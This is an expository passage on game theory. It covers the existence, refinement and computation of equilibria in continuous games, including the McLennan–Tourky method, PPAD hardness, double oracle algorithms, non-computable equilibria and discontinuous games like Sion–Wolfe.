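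If either player uses the Cantor distribution, the expected payoff is zero whatever the other does, so the value is 0. Suppose ν is optimal for player 2. Then player 1 earns at most zero with every x, and averaging over x with the same distribution ν gives

Σ 2⁻ⁿν(φₙ)² ≤ 0.

Every ν(φₙ) is therefore zero, and ν is the Cantor distribution. If μ is optimal for player 1, its expected payoff against y is nonnegative and averages to zero under the Cantor distribution, so it is zero on the Cantor set. This payoff is also a power series in y that converges for |y| < 2, so it is zero for every y. Averaging over y with μ gives Σ 2⁻ⁿμ(φₙ)² = 0, so μ is the Cantor distribution too.

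### Equilibria as limits of finite games

Nash's theorem for finite games gives a second proof that continuous games on metric spaces have mixed equilibria, without using the Fan–Glicksberg theorem. For each k, we choose a finite grid of actions for each player such that every action is within 1/k of a grid point. The game restricted to the grids is finite and has a mixed equilibrium μᵏ, which we regard as a profile of measures on the full action spaces. By weak* compactness, a subsequence converges to a profile μ.

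To show that μ is an equilibrium, take any action a of player i and choose grid points aᵏ that converge to a. Since player i cannot gain by switching to aᵏ in the finite game,

Eᵢ(aᵏ, μᵏ₋ᵢ) ≤ Eᵢ(μᵏ).

Expected payoffs are jointly continuous, so in the limit Eᵢ(a, μ₋ᵢ) ≤ Eᵢ(μ). Continuity ensures that the payoff from a is close to the payoff from a nearby grid point on the left side of the inequality, and that the payoff in the limit is the limit of the payoffs on the right. Either step can fail if payoffs are discontinuous.

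When the distance game is restricted to the grid 0, 1/N, …, 1 with N odd, 1/2 is not a grid point. Player 1 still plays 0 and 1 with equal probability, but player 2 now mixes equally between the two grid points closest to 1/2, and the value is 1/4 + 1/(4N²). As N grows, these two points converge to 1/2, so player 2's mixed strategies converge weak* to the pure strategy 1/2.

We can also avoid choosing a convergent subsequence, as Peng and Peng do to keep their axioms weak. For a finite list D of possible deviations, consider the set of mixed profiles from which no deviation in D is profitable. This set is closed because expected payoffs are continuous, and nonempty because a finite game whose actions include those in D has an equilibrium. Any finite number of these sets have a common point, since we can merge their lists into one. By compactness, all of them have a common point, which is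 an equilibrium. This argument works for all compact Hausdorff action spaces.

Some equilibria are not limits of equilibria on finite grids. *Perfect equilibrium in games with compact action spaces* (Bajoori, Flesch and Vermeulen, 2011) gives an example in which each player chooses a positive integer, the limit point ∞, or a separate action z. The integer m earns 4^{−(m+1)} against 1 and loses 2^{−(m+2)} against m + 1, and all other payoffs are zero. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose each integer m with probability 2^{−(m+1)} and each of ∞ and z with probability 1/4, because every action then earns zero. Suppose equilibria on finite grids converged to this one. Eventually both players would use 1 and z with positive probability. If player 1's grid contained an integer at least as large as every integer in player 2's, that integer would have a positive expected payoff, since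 it earns a positive amount against 1 and loses to nothing in player 2's grid. But z earns zero and is optimal, so player 1's largest integer must be smaller than player 2's. By symmetry, player 2's largest integer must also be smaller than player 1's, which is a contradiction.

An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Every equilibrium of a continuous game is a limit of ε-equilibria on finite grids, with ε tending to zero, because it is a limit of finitely supported profiles and the payoffs are continuous.

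### How equilibria change with payoffs

The same limit argument works when the payoffs change instead of the grids. Suppose continuous payoffs uᵏ converge uniformly to u, and equilibria μᵏ of the corresponding games converge to μ. Replacing uᵏ with u changes every expected payoff by at most the largest difference between uᵏ and u, so the equilibrium inequalities hold in the limit, and μ is an equilibrium for u. The map from payoffs to sets of equilibria therefore has a closed graph, and since the mixed profiles form a compact set, it is upper hemicontinuous. In particular, if a game has only one equilibrium, all equilibria of games with nearby payoffs are close to it.

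The map is not lower hemicontinuous. If a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives εx, the only optimal choice for ε > 0 is 1, but at ε = 0 every choice is optimal.

Equilibria that are close in the weak* topology can also differ in form. If we stop Gross's series after N terms, the payoff is separable, so the moment argument gives an equilibrium in which each player uses at most N + 1 actions. As N grows, the payoffs converge uniformly to H, so these equilibria converge to the only equilibrium of H, the pair of Cantor distributions. The number of actions each player uses grows without bound, because a weak* limit of measures on at most k points is itself a measure on at most k points.

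Khan and colleagues prove that the set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous in the payoffs for all bounded payoffs, including discontinuous ones, but they allow mixed strategies that are only finitely additive.

### An equilibrium in weakly dominated actions

An action is weakly dominated if some other strategy earns at least as much against every choice the opponents can make, and strictly more against at least one. Every finite game has an equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated actions. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibria (1975), which are limits of best responses to opponents who make small mistakes, all avoid them. *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1995) gives a continuous game whose only equilibrium consists of weakly dominated actions.

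Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *On Equilibrium Refinement for Discontinuous Games*, uses payoffs with this property as part of a larger example. Two players choose numbers in [0, 1/2]. A player who chooses x against y receives

x if x ≤ y/2, and y(1 − x)/(2 − y) if x > y/2.

The two formulas agree at x = y/2, so the payoff is continuous. For y > 0 it rises in x until x = y/2 and then falls, so each player's best response is half the other's number. If y = 0, every x earns zero.

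The action 0 always gives a payoff of zero, while every positive action gives a positive payoff unless the opponent chooses 0. So every positive action weakly dominates 0. Yet (0, 0) is an equilibrium, because neither player can get a positive payoff when the other chooses 0.

No other equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies. Suppose player 2 sometimes chooses a positive number, and let s be the largest number in the support of player 2's strategy. Player 1's payoff strictly decreases in x above s/2, so player 1 never chooses more than s/2. Player 1 also never chooses 0, because every positive number earns more. The same reasoning then shows that player 2 never chooses more than s/4, which contradicts the definition of s. So player 2 always chooses 0, and by symmetry so does player 1.

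On a finite grid 0, h, 2h, …, both players choosing h is an equilibrium, and h is not weakly dominated because it is the unique best response to 2h. As h → 0, these equilibria converge to (0, 0), and 0 is weakly dominated, so a limit of undominated actions can be weakly dominated. Bajoori and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a finite game, where the set of undominated strategies is closed.

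On an infinite action space, a player usually cannot give every action positive probability, so Simon and Stinchcombe instead required mistakes to give positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions. They proved that the resulting perfect equilibria exist in continuous games and put weight only on undominated actions and limits of such actions. Bajoori and colleagues strengthened this by showing that the whole mixed strategy is a limit of undominated mixed strategies. This condition is stronger even in finite games, because a mixture of undominated actions can itself be dominated. Suppose a player has three actions, which earn 4, 0 and 3 against one choice of the opponent and 0, 4 and 3 against another. None of the three is weakly dominated by another, but an equal mixture of the first two earns 2 in both cases, while the third earns 3. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A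 general definition of perfect equilibrium*, adopt the stronger condition and prove that their perfect equilibria satisfy it in all continuous games with compact metric action spaces.

Simon and Stinchcombe also defined perfect equilibria as limits of approximately perfect equilibria on finite grids, but this definition can select a dominated action even when a player has a dominant one, which is optimal whatever the opponents do. Bajoori and colleagues give an example on [0, 1] in which player 2's dominant action is 0, but the grids 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 for player 2 leave it out. If player 1 nearly always plays 0 and otherwise mostly plays 1/n, player 2's best grid action is 1, and the limit is the equilibrium (0, 1). They avoid this by requiring best responses on the grid to be close to best responses in the original game.

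## Computing fixed points and equilibria

Kakutani's proof passes to a convergent subsequence without specifying which one, so it gives no procedure for finding a fixed point. McLennan and Tourky proved the theorem using a sequence whose terms we can compute one after another and whose limit points are all fixed points.

### An imitation game at each step

Let F satisfy Kakutani's hypotheses on a compact convex set C, and let x₁ be any point in C. Suppose we already have points x₁, …, xₘ and an image point yⱼ in F(xⱼ) for each j. Two players, the mover and the imitator, each choose a number from 1 to m. If the mover chooses i and the imitator chooses j, the mover receives −|xᵢ − yⱼ|², and the imitator receives 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

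Let ρ be the imitator's mixed strategy in an equilibrium of this finite game. The next point of the sequence is the average of the image points with weights ρ:

xₘ₊₁ = ρ₁y₁ + … + ρₘyₘ.

Expanding the square around this average gives

Σ ρⱼ|xᵢ − yⱼ|² = |xᵢ − xₘ₊₁|² + Σ ρⱼ|yⱼ − xₘ₊₁|².

The left side is the mover's expected loss from choosing i, and the last sum does not depend on i. The mover's best replies are therefore the numbers i for which xᵢ is closest to xₘ₊₁. The imitator uses only numbers that the mover also uses, so every j with ρⱼ > 0 is one of these best replies. Thus xₘ₊₁ is an average of image points chosen at the earlier points closest to xₘ₊₁.

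Since C is compact, the sequence has a limit point x*. For any ε > 0, some point xₗ and some later point xₘ₊₁ both lie within ε of x*. The earlier points closest to xₘ₊₁ are then within 2ε of it, and so within 3ε of x*. Hence some points arbitrarily close to x* are averages of values of F taken at points arbitrarily close to x*. If x* were outside F(x*), upper hemicontinuity and the convexity of F(x*) would keep all such averages away from x*, so x* is a fixed point.

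### Following a path to an equilibrium

The proof still needs an equilibrium of each imitation game, and using a fixed-point theorem to get one would be circular. McLennan and Tourky instead use a method that Carlton Lemke published in 1965, a year after he and J. T. Howson published an algorithm for finding an equilibrium of any finite two-player game.

A mixed strategy ρ of the imitator has label i if ρᵢ = 0 or if i is a best reply for the mover against ρ. If ρ has all m labels, every number the imitator uses is a best reply for the mover. The mover can then choose uniformly among those numbers, and this uniform strategy and ρ form an equilibrium. So it is enough to find a ρ with all m labels.

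We assume for now that, for every mixed strategy of the imitator, the number of pure strategies it leaves unused plus the number of the mover's best replies to it is at most m. The mixed strategies for which this sum equals m are isolated points, called vertices. Those for which it equals m − 1 form line segments, each joining two vertices.

We fix a number s and start where the imitator always plays s. Every other number is unused, so only the label s can be missing. Let i be the mover's best reply. If i = s, we have an equilibrium. Otherwise label i appears twice, because i is both unused and a best reply. We can therefore raise ρᵢ above zero without losing a label, which moves us along a segment until we gain a new label at its other end. If the new label is s, we have finished. If not, it duplicates a label we already had, and we leave along the segment that drops the older copy.

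Each vertex that lacks the label s has exactly one duplicated label, so it has two segments, one for giving up each copy. The starting vertex has only one segment, because the mover always has at least one best reply. The path never returns to a vertex, because that would require an extra segment. Since there are finitely many vertices, the path must end, and it can end only at a vertex with every label. If a game violates the assumption about totals, we perturb its payoffs slightly and take a limit of the perturbed games' equilibria.

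### Bisection on the threshold map

We now run the method on the threshold map, starting from x₁ = 0. The map sends 0 to 1, so x₂ = 1, and it sends 1 back to 0. In the game with these two points, the mover loses 1 if the numbers match and nothing if they differ, so the game is in effect matching pennies. The imitator plays each number with probability ½, so x₃ = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.

The path to x₄ starts with the imitator playing the newest point, 0.5, whose image is 1. The average of the images is then 1, so the mover's best reply is the point 1. As the imitator moves probability from 0.5 to 1, the average falls. When it reaches 0.75, the points 0.5 and 1 are equally close to it, so 0.5 also becomes a best reply and the path ends, giving x₄ = 0.75.

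The same happens at every later step. The next point cannot be 1, because the closest earlier point would be 1 itself, whose image is 0. For a similar reason it cannot be 0. It must therefore average images of both kinds, which requires it to be equally close to a point below 0.7 and a point above 0.7. Only the midpoint between the two nearest neighbours of 0.7 qualifies. The sequence is

0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875, 0.71875, 0.703125, …

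From x₃ on, xₘ lies within 2^{2−m} of the fixed point 0.7, so x₁₂ is accurate to 0.001. However, none of these points is close to its own image. For example, the image of 0.703125 is 0. The weights on the two neighbours' images converge to 0.7 and 0.3, as in Kakutani's construction.

Repeated best responses in matching pennies cycle for ever through the corners (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The imitation method starts with the same four points if we choose the newest point whenever it alone solves the imitation game. The fifth point must be an average of the corners' images, and the corners whose images it averages must be among those nearest to it. Only (1/2, 1/2), the equilibrium, meets this condition.

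McLennan and Tourky show that the method mixes iteration with bisection when f is a continuous function on an interval and has a single fixed point. The next point is f(xₘ) if this is at least as close to xₘ as to the nearest earlier point on the other side of the fixed point. Otherwise, it is the midpoint of xₘ and that earlier point. For f(x) = −0.9x, starting from 1, the first five points are 1, −0.9, 0.05, −0.045 and 0.0025, while the fifth point of plain iteration is 0.6561.

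They also tested the method in 500 dimensions, on random functions that expand distances in some regions but contract them near one known fixed point. In the first set of 1,000 functions, it always reached an approximate fixed point, after a median of 9 steps. In the second set, it succeeded 979 times within 200 steps, with a median of 26. Plain iteration converged in none of the 2,000 runs. These functions all have an attracting fixed point, so the tests give little evidence about harder cases.

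The *mclennan_tourky* function in the QuantEcon software library applies the method to the best-response map of any finite game. In its three-player example, a safe action gives a payoff of 1, and a risky action gives 2 if nobody else takes it and 0 otherwise. After 18 steps, each player chooses the safe action with probability 0.707108, compared with the exact value of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707107 in the symmetric equilibrium.

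### The class PPAD

Such a path can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. Savani and von Stengel (2016), in *Unit Vector Games*, describe examples that Walter Morris built in 1994, in which every Lemke path is this long. Imitation games turn these into two-player games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm is equally slow. Those games have an equilibrium that uses every action, so we can find it quickly by equating the payoffs of each player's actions. Savani and von Stengel construct other games on which both the path method and a search through the possible sets of actions are slow. McLennan and Tourky show, however, that the path length is at most polynomial in m for games that arise from points in a space of fixed dimension.

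In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution exists because a path must end somewhere. Its standard problem uses a network whose points are the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. Two short programs describe the network by computing a successor S(x) and a predecessor P(x) for each string x. An arrow runs from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each string therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and cycles. The string 00…0 has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find another string at an end of a line.

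Such a string must exist because the line from 00…0 must end. Following the line may take about 2ⁿ steps, and inspecting the programs may not reveal a shortcut. PPAD is the class of search problems that we can translate into this one in polynomial time and whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

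Finding any one equilibrium of a two-player game with rational payoffs is PPAD-complete, as Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, and Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, proved. Finding the equilibrium at the end of a particular Lemke–Howson path is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities such as 1/√2, which can't be written in finitely many digits, so computer scientists treat approximate and exact computation as separate problems. Approximating an equilibrium to a given accuracy is in PPAD. Computing one exactly is in FIXP, a class that Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined for exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026),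 restricting FIXP to piecewise-linear functions gives PPAD. The same paper cites a first-price auction with private information in which approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete and computing one exactly is FIXP-complete.

In *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023) build a component that solves certain convex optimisation problems, including quadratic ones, inside a piecewise-linear function. With this component, an existence proof in which each player solves such a problem becomes a proof that exact rational solutions exist and that finding one is in PPAD.

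Although computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, rough approximations can be found in polynomial time. For two-player games with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium for any ε above about 0.30954. The previous best guarantee was 1/3.

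### Kakutani's theorem as a computational problem

Before asking how hard it is to find a fixed point of a set-valued map F, we must specify how an algorithm receives the map. In 1994 Papadimitriou assumed that the input lists the corners of each image, so each image must be a polytope. The sets of optimal strategies in general concave games do not fit this format. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead represent the images by a separation oracle, a program that takes two points x and z and either confirms that z is in F(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from F(x). In the weak version, the program may err within a small tolerance. With such an oracle, the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for convex optimisation, can approximate the point of F(x) nearest to x.

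Given an accuracy α, a solution is a pair of points x and z with z in F(x) and |x − z| ≤ α. The threshold map shows that a closed graph does not guarantee that an algorithm will find one. Every x below 0.7 is more than 0.3 away from its image, and every x above 0.7 is more than 0.7 away. For α < 0.3, every solution has x = 0.7, and an algorithm that examines finitely many points may miss that point.

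The formulation therefore requires F to be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, every point of F(x) lies within L|x − x′| of F(x′). With a weak oracle, each image must also contain a ball of some fixed radius. An algorithm may instead answer with evidence that the input violates these conditions, so every input has a valid answer.

Under these conditions, finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows because Brouwer's theorem is a special case. To prove membership, Papadimitriou and colleagues label each vertex x of a fine subdivision by the direction from x to the nearest point of F(x), then apply Sperner's lemma. Labels based on arbitrarily chosen points of F(x) can be misleading, but when F is Lipschitz, the nearest point changes little between neighbouring vertices.

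Best-response maps often jump, as the threshold map does. Papadimitriou and colleagues subtract a small quadratic penalty from each payoff in a concave game, much as Geanakoplos did. The penalty makes every best response unique and limits how fast it can change. They use a quantitative version of the maximum theorem to show that approximating an equilibrium of a concave game is in PPAD. The problem is PPAD-hard even if each strategy set is a box and the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree. Every player in such a game has exactly one best response, so the difficulty does not come from ties. The complexity of Rosen's games with a unique equilibrium remains open, and Papadimitriou and colleagues suspect that they are easier.

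### Correlated equilibria of concave games

Correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium and can be easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile at random and privately recommends to each player their own part of it, and no player can gain by departing from any recommendation if the others follow theirs. For a finite game given as a payoff table, the correlated equilibria are the solutions of a linear program, so we can find one in polynomial time.

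Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, show that this advantage disappears in concave games. Take a function f on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and let the payoffs be

u₁ = −|x − y|² and u₂ = −|y − f(x)|².

In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must equal the conditional mean of y, and each recommended y must equal the conditional mean of f(x). Every recommended x is therefore an average of values of f at recommended points, so the set S of recommended x lies in the convex hull of f(S). Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set. If a fixed set has only one point, that point is a fixed point of f.

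A cycle of f is also a fixed set, and it may be far from any fixed point. To handle cycles, the proof replaces f by f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x), which has the same fixed points but, for small α, moves each point only a small part of the way to f(x). A cycle of k points then stays within a small region. The displacements f(x) − x sum to zero around the cycle, and they are nearly equal because the points are close together. Each displacement is therefore small, so every point of the cycle is an approximate fixed point. For general fixed sets, the proof uses several values of α at once.

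Finding a correlated equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even in two-player games with these quadratic payoffs, if the distribution may use at most d^C profiles and the error must be below a suitable inverse power of d. For any fixed C, algorithms that learn about the game only by evaluating payoffs need roughly 2^{d/log d} evaluations, and this lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. The limit on the error depends on the limit on the number of profiles, because iterating f easily produces an ε-fixed set if about 1/ε points are allowed.

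Approximation is easier when the deviations are restricted. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives an approximation scheme for general concave games in which players may consider only a family of deviations with polynomially many dimensions. The scheme runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε.

### The double oracle method

Writing down a mixed strategy in a continuous game may require infinitely many numbers. The double oracle method works with finite lists of actions and extends them when a player could do better with an action outside the list. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced it for finite games in 2003. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extended it to two-player zero-sum continuous games.

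In each round, we solve the game restricted to the current strategy lists by linear programming. We then find each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's strategy in this solution, and add it to that player's list. Player 1's best response gives an upper bound on the value of the full game, and player 2's gives a lower bound. If the bounds differ by at most ε, the solution of the restricted game is an ε-equilibrium of the full game and we stop.

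Here is the method on the distance game, when both lists start with the action 0.

| Round | Player 1's list | Player 2's list | Equilibrium of the restricted game | New action | Bounds on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | y = 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | both mix equally | y = 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | y = 1/2; x = 1 with probability p | y = p, unless p = 1/2 | p(1 − p) and 1/4 |

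In round 4, any p from 1/4 to 3/4 gives an equilibrium of the restricted game. If the linear program returns 1/2, we have the exact solution. If it returns 1/4, player 2 adds the action 1/4, and p must then be at least 3/8. A solver that always returns the smallest possible p produces 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, without ever reaching 1/2. The gap between the bounds still shrinks by a factor of four each round, so the method stops for every ε > 0.

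Adam and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For ε > 0, the method stops after finitely many rounds. For ε = 0, it either stops at an equilibrium or produces a sequence whose weak* limit points are all equilibria. Suppose the restricted equilibria converge along a subsequence to (μ, ν). Any action that player 2 adds is available in all later rounds, so it does no better than ν against μ. By continuity, the same holds for limits of added actions. Any other action does no better against the current strategy than the best response added in that round, so in the limit it does no better than one of these limit actions, and hence no better than ν. The same argument applies to player 1.

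The whole sequence need not converge. If player 1 has two copies of every action, the method can alternate between the copies for ever.

Adam and colleagues compared the double oracle method with fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. In one game, both players choose actions from [−1, 1] and the payoff is 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. In its equilibrium, player 1 plays 0.2 and player 2 plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise. The double oracle bounds converged to the value, −0.48, much faster than those of fictitious play. In a second game, the double oracle method found a mixture of four actions, while fictitious play spread probability around the same four points. They also tested a continuous version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two armies divide their forces among battlefields, and found that the speed depended strongly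 on the starting lists.

Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, proved the same convergence theorem for any finite number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. They measure convergence by the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one mixed strategy into another. On compact sets, convergence in this distance is equivalent to weak* convergence. On the polynomial game of Stein and colleagues, the method found the same equilibrium as they did. In 100 random five-player games with polynomial payoffs, it reached a 0.01-equilibrium after about five rounds and 0.78 seconds on average.

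The guarantee requires an exact best response in each round, which means maximising a function that may have many local maxima, though Kroupa and Votroubek used local solvers in some examples. Each round also requires an equilibrium of a finite game, which is PPAD-hard to find for general payoffs. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs finite games with about k states that need at least 2^{k−1} rounds when ties among equilibria and best responses are broken in the worst way, although each player has an equilibrium strategy that mixes only two policies.

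### Exact equilibria that no algorithm can compute

All these methods approximate equilibria, and for some continuous games no algorithm can do more, because the payoffs are computable but no equilibrium is. This follows from Peng and Peng's equivalence between the existence theorem and weak König's lemma. The lemma fails if we admit only computable objects, because some computable infinite trees of finite 0–1 sequences have no computable infinite branch.

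Even a one-player game can have no computable equilibrium. Suppose the player chooses an infinite 0–1 sequence and incurs a loss if it leaves a given tree, which has infinite branches but no computable ones. An optimal mixed strategy has expected loss zero, so it gives probability zero to every finite sequence outside the tree. Suppose we could compute its probabilities to any accuracy. If a finite sequence has probability greater than η, one of its two one-digit extensions has probability at least η/2. Computing both probabilities to within η/8 identifies an extension with probability greater than η/4, which must be in the tree. Repeating this step would compute an infinite branch, which is impossible.

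Smoothness does not remove the problem, since Peng and Peng prove the same equivalence for symmetric zero-sum games on [0, 1] whose payoffs are power series with rational coefficients that converge everywhere. Polynomial payoffs with rational coefficients avoid it. Such a game has an equilibrium that uses a bounded number of actions, and the conditions on those actions and their probabilities are polynomial equations and inequalities, which have a solution in algebraic numbers whenever they have a real one.

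Proving that approximate equilibria exist takes weaker axioms than proving that exact ones do. Peng and Peng prove in their weak base theory, without weak König's lemma, that for each ε > 0 every continuous game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes finitely many actions with rational probabilities. We choose a grid so fine that moving an action to a nearby grid point changes the player's payoff by at most ε/4, and round the payoffs on the grid to rational numbers. We then list the rational mixed profiles and test them in turn until we find one from which no player can gain ε/4 by deviating in the rounded game. The search may be extremely slow, but Nash's theorem guarantees that it succeeds. The errors from the grid and the rounding add at most ε/2, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

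We can therefore compute a 2⁻ᵏ-equilibrium for every k and still be unable to compute an equilibrium. In the tree game, following a long finite branch loses very little, but the branch may stop, and the next approximation may start in a different direction. Some subsequence of the approximations converges, but no algorithm can both select one and compute how close its terms are to the limit. The same applies to the points in McLennan and Tourky's sequence, because Brouwer's theorem is also equivalent to weak König's lemma, so some computable functions have no computable fixed point.

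If a computable continuous game has a unique equilibrium, we can compute it. We can recognise in finite time when a small closed region of the space of mixed profiles contains no equilibrium, so by compactness we can eventually rule out everything outside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, at least one is always nearly computable. Peng and Peng's construction implies that every computable continuous game has an equilibrium that is "low" in the sense of computability theory, which means it contains too little information to decide which programs halt.

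## Discontinuous payoffs and non-compact strategy sets

The existence proofs for continuous games all pass to a limit, and under weak* convergence expected payoffs are guaranteed to converge only if the payoff functions are continuous. In many economic models, however, payoffs jump. A firm that raises its price above a rival's can lose all its customers at once, and a bidder who raises a losing bid above the highest one wins.

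Khan and colleagues give an example with two shops on a street that runs from 0 to 1. Customers are spread evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. Shop 1 can choose any location x in [0, 0.8], and shop 2 any location y in [0.8, 1]. If x < y, shop 1 serves the fraction (x + y)/2 of the customers and shop 2 serves the rest. If both choose 0.8, each serves half.

Shop 2 does best at 0.8 whatever shop 1 does. Against any y above 0.8, shop 1's only best response is also 0.8. But 0.8 is not a best response to y = 0.8, because it earns 0.5 while a location slightly to the left earns almost 0.8. So shop 1's best-response graph is missing the limit point (0.8, 0.8). Shop 1 has no best response to 0.8, since it can always move a little closer, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

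The locations 0.8 − 1/k converge to 0.8, and the corresponding pure strategies converge in the weak* topology. Shop 1's payoff against y = 0.8 converges to 0.8 along this sequence, but at the limit it is only 0.5. Both shops are at 0.8 in the limit, so the information that shop 1 was always on the left is lost. Some games have no approximate equilibria, but this one does, because at (0.8 − 1/k, 0.8) shop 1 can gain less than 1/(2k) by deviating and shop 2 can gain nothing.

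### Choosing the larger integer

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described a game in which two players each choose a positive integer. The player with the larger integer wins one unit from the other, and neither wins anything in a tie.

For any mixed strategy of player 1 and any ε > 0, there is an integer N that player 1 exceeds with probability less than ε, so player 2 earns more than 1 − 2ε by choosing N + 1. Player 1 can therefore guarantee no more than −1, and by symmetry player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to no bound below 1. At any profile, each player can deviate to earn a payoff arbitrarily close to 1. Since their current payoffs sum to zero, at least one player earns 0 or less and can gain any amount below 1 by deviating. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

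Suppose two players each name an integer and the larger one wins. The payoffs are continuous, as every function on the integers is, and the only missing hypothesis is compactness. Adding a point ∞ as the limit of the integers would make the action set compact but the payoff discontinuous. As both integers grow without bound, the payoff tends to 1 if player 1 stays ahead and to −1 if player 2 does, so no payoff at (∞, ∞) would make the function continuous. If ∞ beats every integer and ties with itself, (∞, ∞) is an equilibrium. If ∞ is a bad choice, the game still has no equilibrium. The top choice is also bad in Ville's 1938 example of a game without a value, where players choose numbers in the unit interval and the higher number wins, except that 1 is strictly dominated.

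In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart cite a recent theorem by Holzman on games whose only outcomes are a win or a loss. Such a game and all its subgames satisfy the minimax equation exactly when no subgame is a copy of a larger-number game.

When strategy sets are unbounded, we need another condition to keep strategies from going off to infinity. *Nash's Existence Theorem for Non-Compact Strategy Sets* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) allows convex strategy sets in a reflexive Banach space, such as ℓ², where bounded closed convex sets are weakly compact. It assumes that each player's loss is weakly continuous in the whole profile and convex in that player's own strategy. In place of compactness, it assumes that there is a fixed profile p such that, for every profile q outside some bounded set, the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone from q to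 their strategy in p is positive.

The theorem also needs closed strategy sets, but its statement omits this assumption. A game in which a single player chooses x in (0, 1] and loses x satisfies the stated conditions, but the player has no optimal choice. With closed sets, the condition is easiest to check in zero-sum games. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 choose real numbers x and y, and player 1 pays player 2 the amount x² + xy − y². Then (0, 0) is an equilibrium although neither strategy set is bounded.

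### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed that compact action spaces are not enough when payoffs jump. Two players choose x and y in [0, 1], and player 2 pays player 1

K(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
K(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
K(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

The game is a version of Colonel Blotto with two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between the battlefields, and player 2 already has an extra half unit on the second. Player 1 sends x to the first battlefield and player 2 sends y. A player scores 1 for winning a battlefield and −1 for losing it, and K is player 1's total score plus 1.

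Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. Against y = 0 this earns 2/3, and against every other y it earns exactly 1/3.

No mixed strategy f guarantees player 1 more than 1/3. Let a be the probability that f assigns to numbers below 1/2. If player 2 chooses y = 1, player 1 wins only with x below 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most a. If player 2 instead chooses y just below 1/2, player 1 loses with nearly every x below 1/2 and wins with every x from 1/2 up. As y approaches 1/2 from below, the expected payoff approaches (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. The smaller of a and 1 − 2a is at most 1/3, so the lower value is 1/3.

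Player 2 can keep player 1's expected payoff at or below 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Player 1 then gets 3/7 by choosing 0, 1 or any number strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, and less by choosing anything else.

To show that player 2 can do no better, take any mixed strategy g. Let p, q, r and s be the probabilities that it gives to [0, 1/2), {1/2}, (1/2, 1) and {1}. Player 1 has three useful replies:

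| Reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| x = 0 | at least r + s − p |
| x = 1 | p + q + r |
| x just below 1/2 | approaches p − q − r + s |

Weighting the rows by 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 gives an average of (3p + 3q + 5r + 3s)/7, which is at least 3/7. One of the replies must therefore earn at least 3/7, or come as close to it as player 1 likes. The upper value is 3/7, and both values match those that Aspect and Ewerhart quote from Sion and Wolfe.

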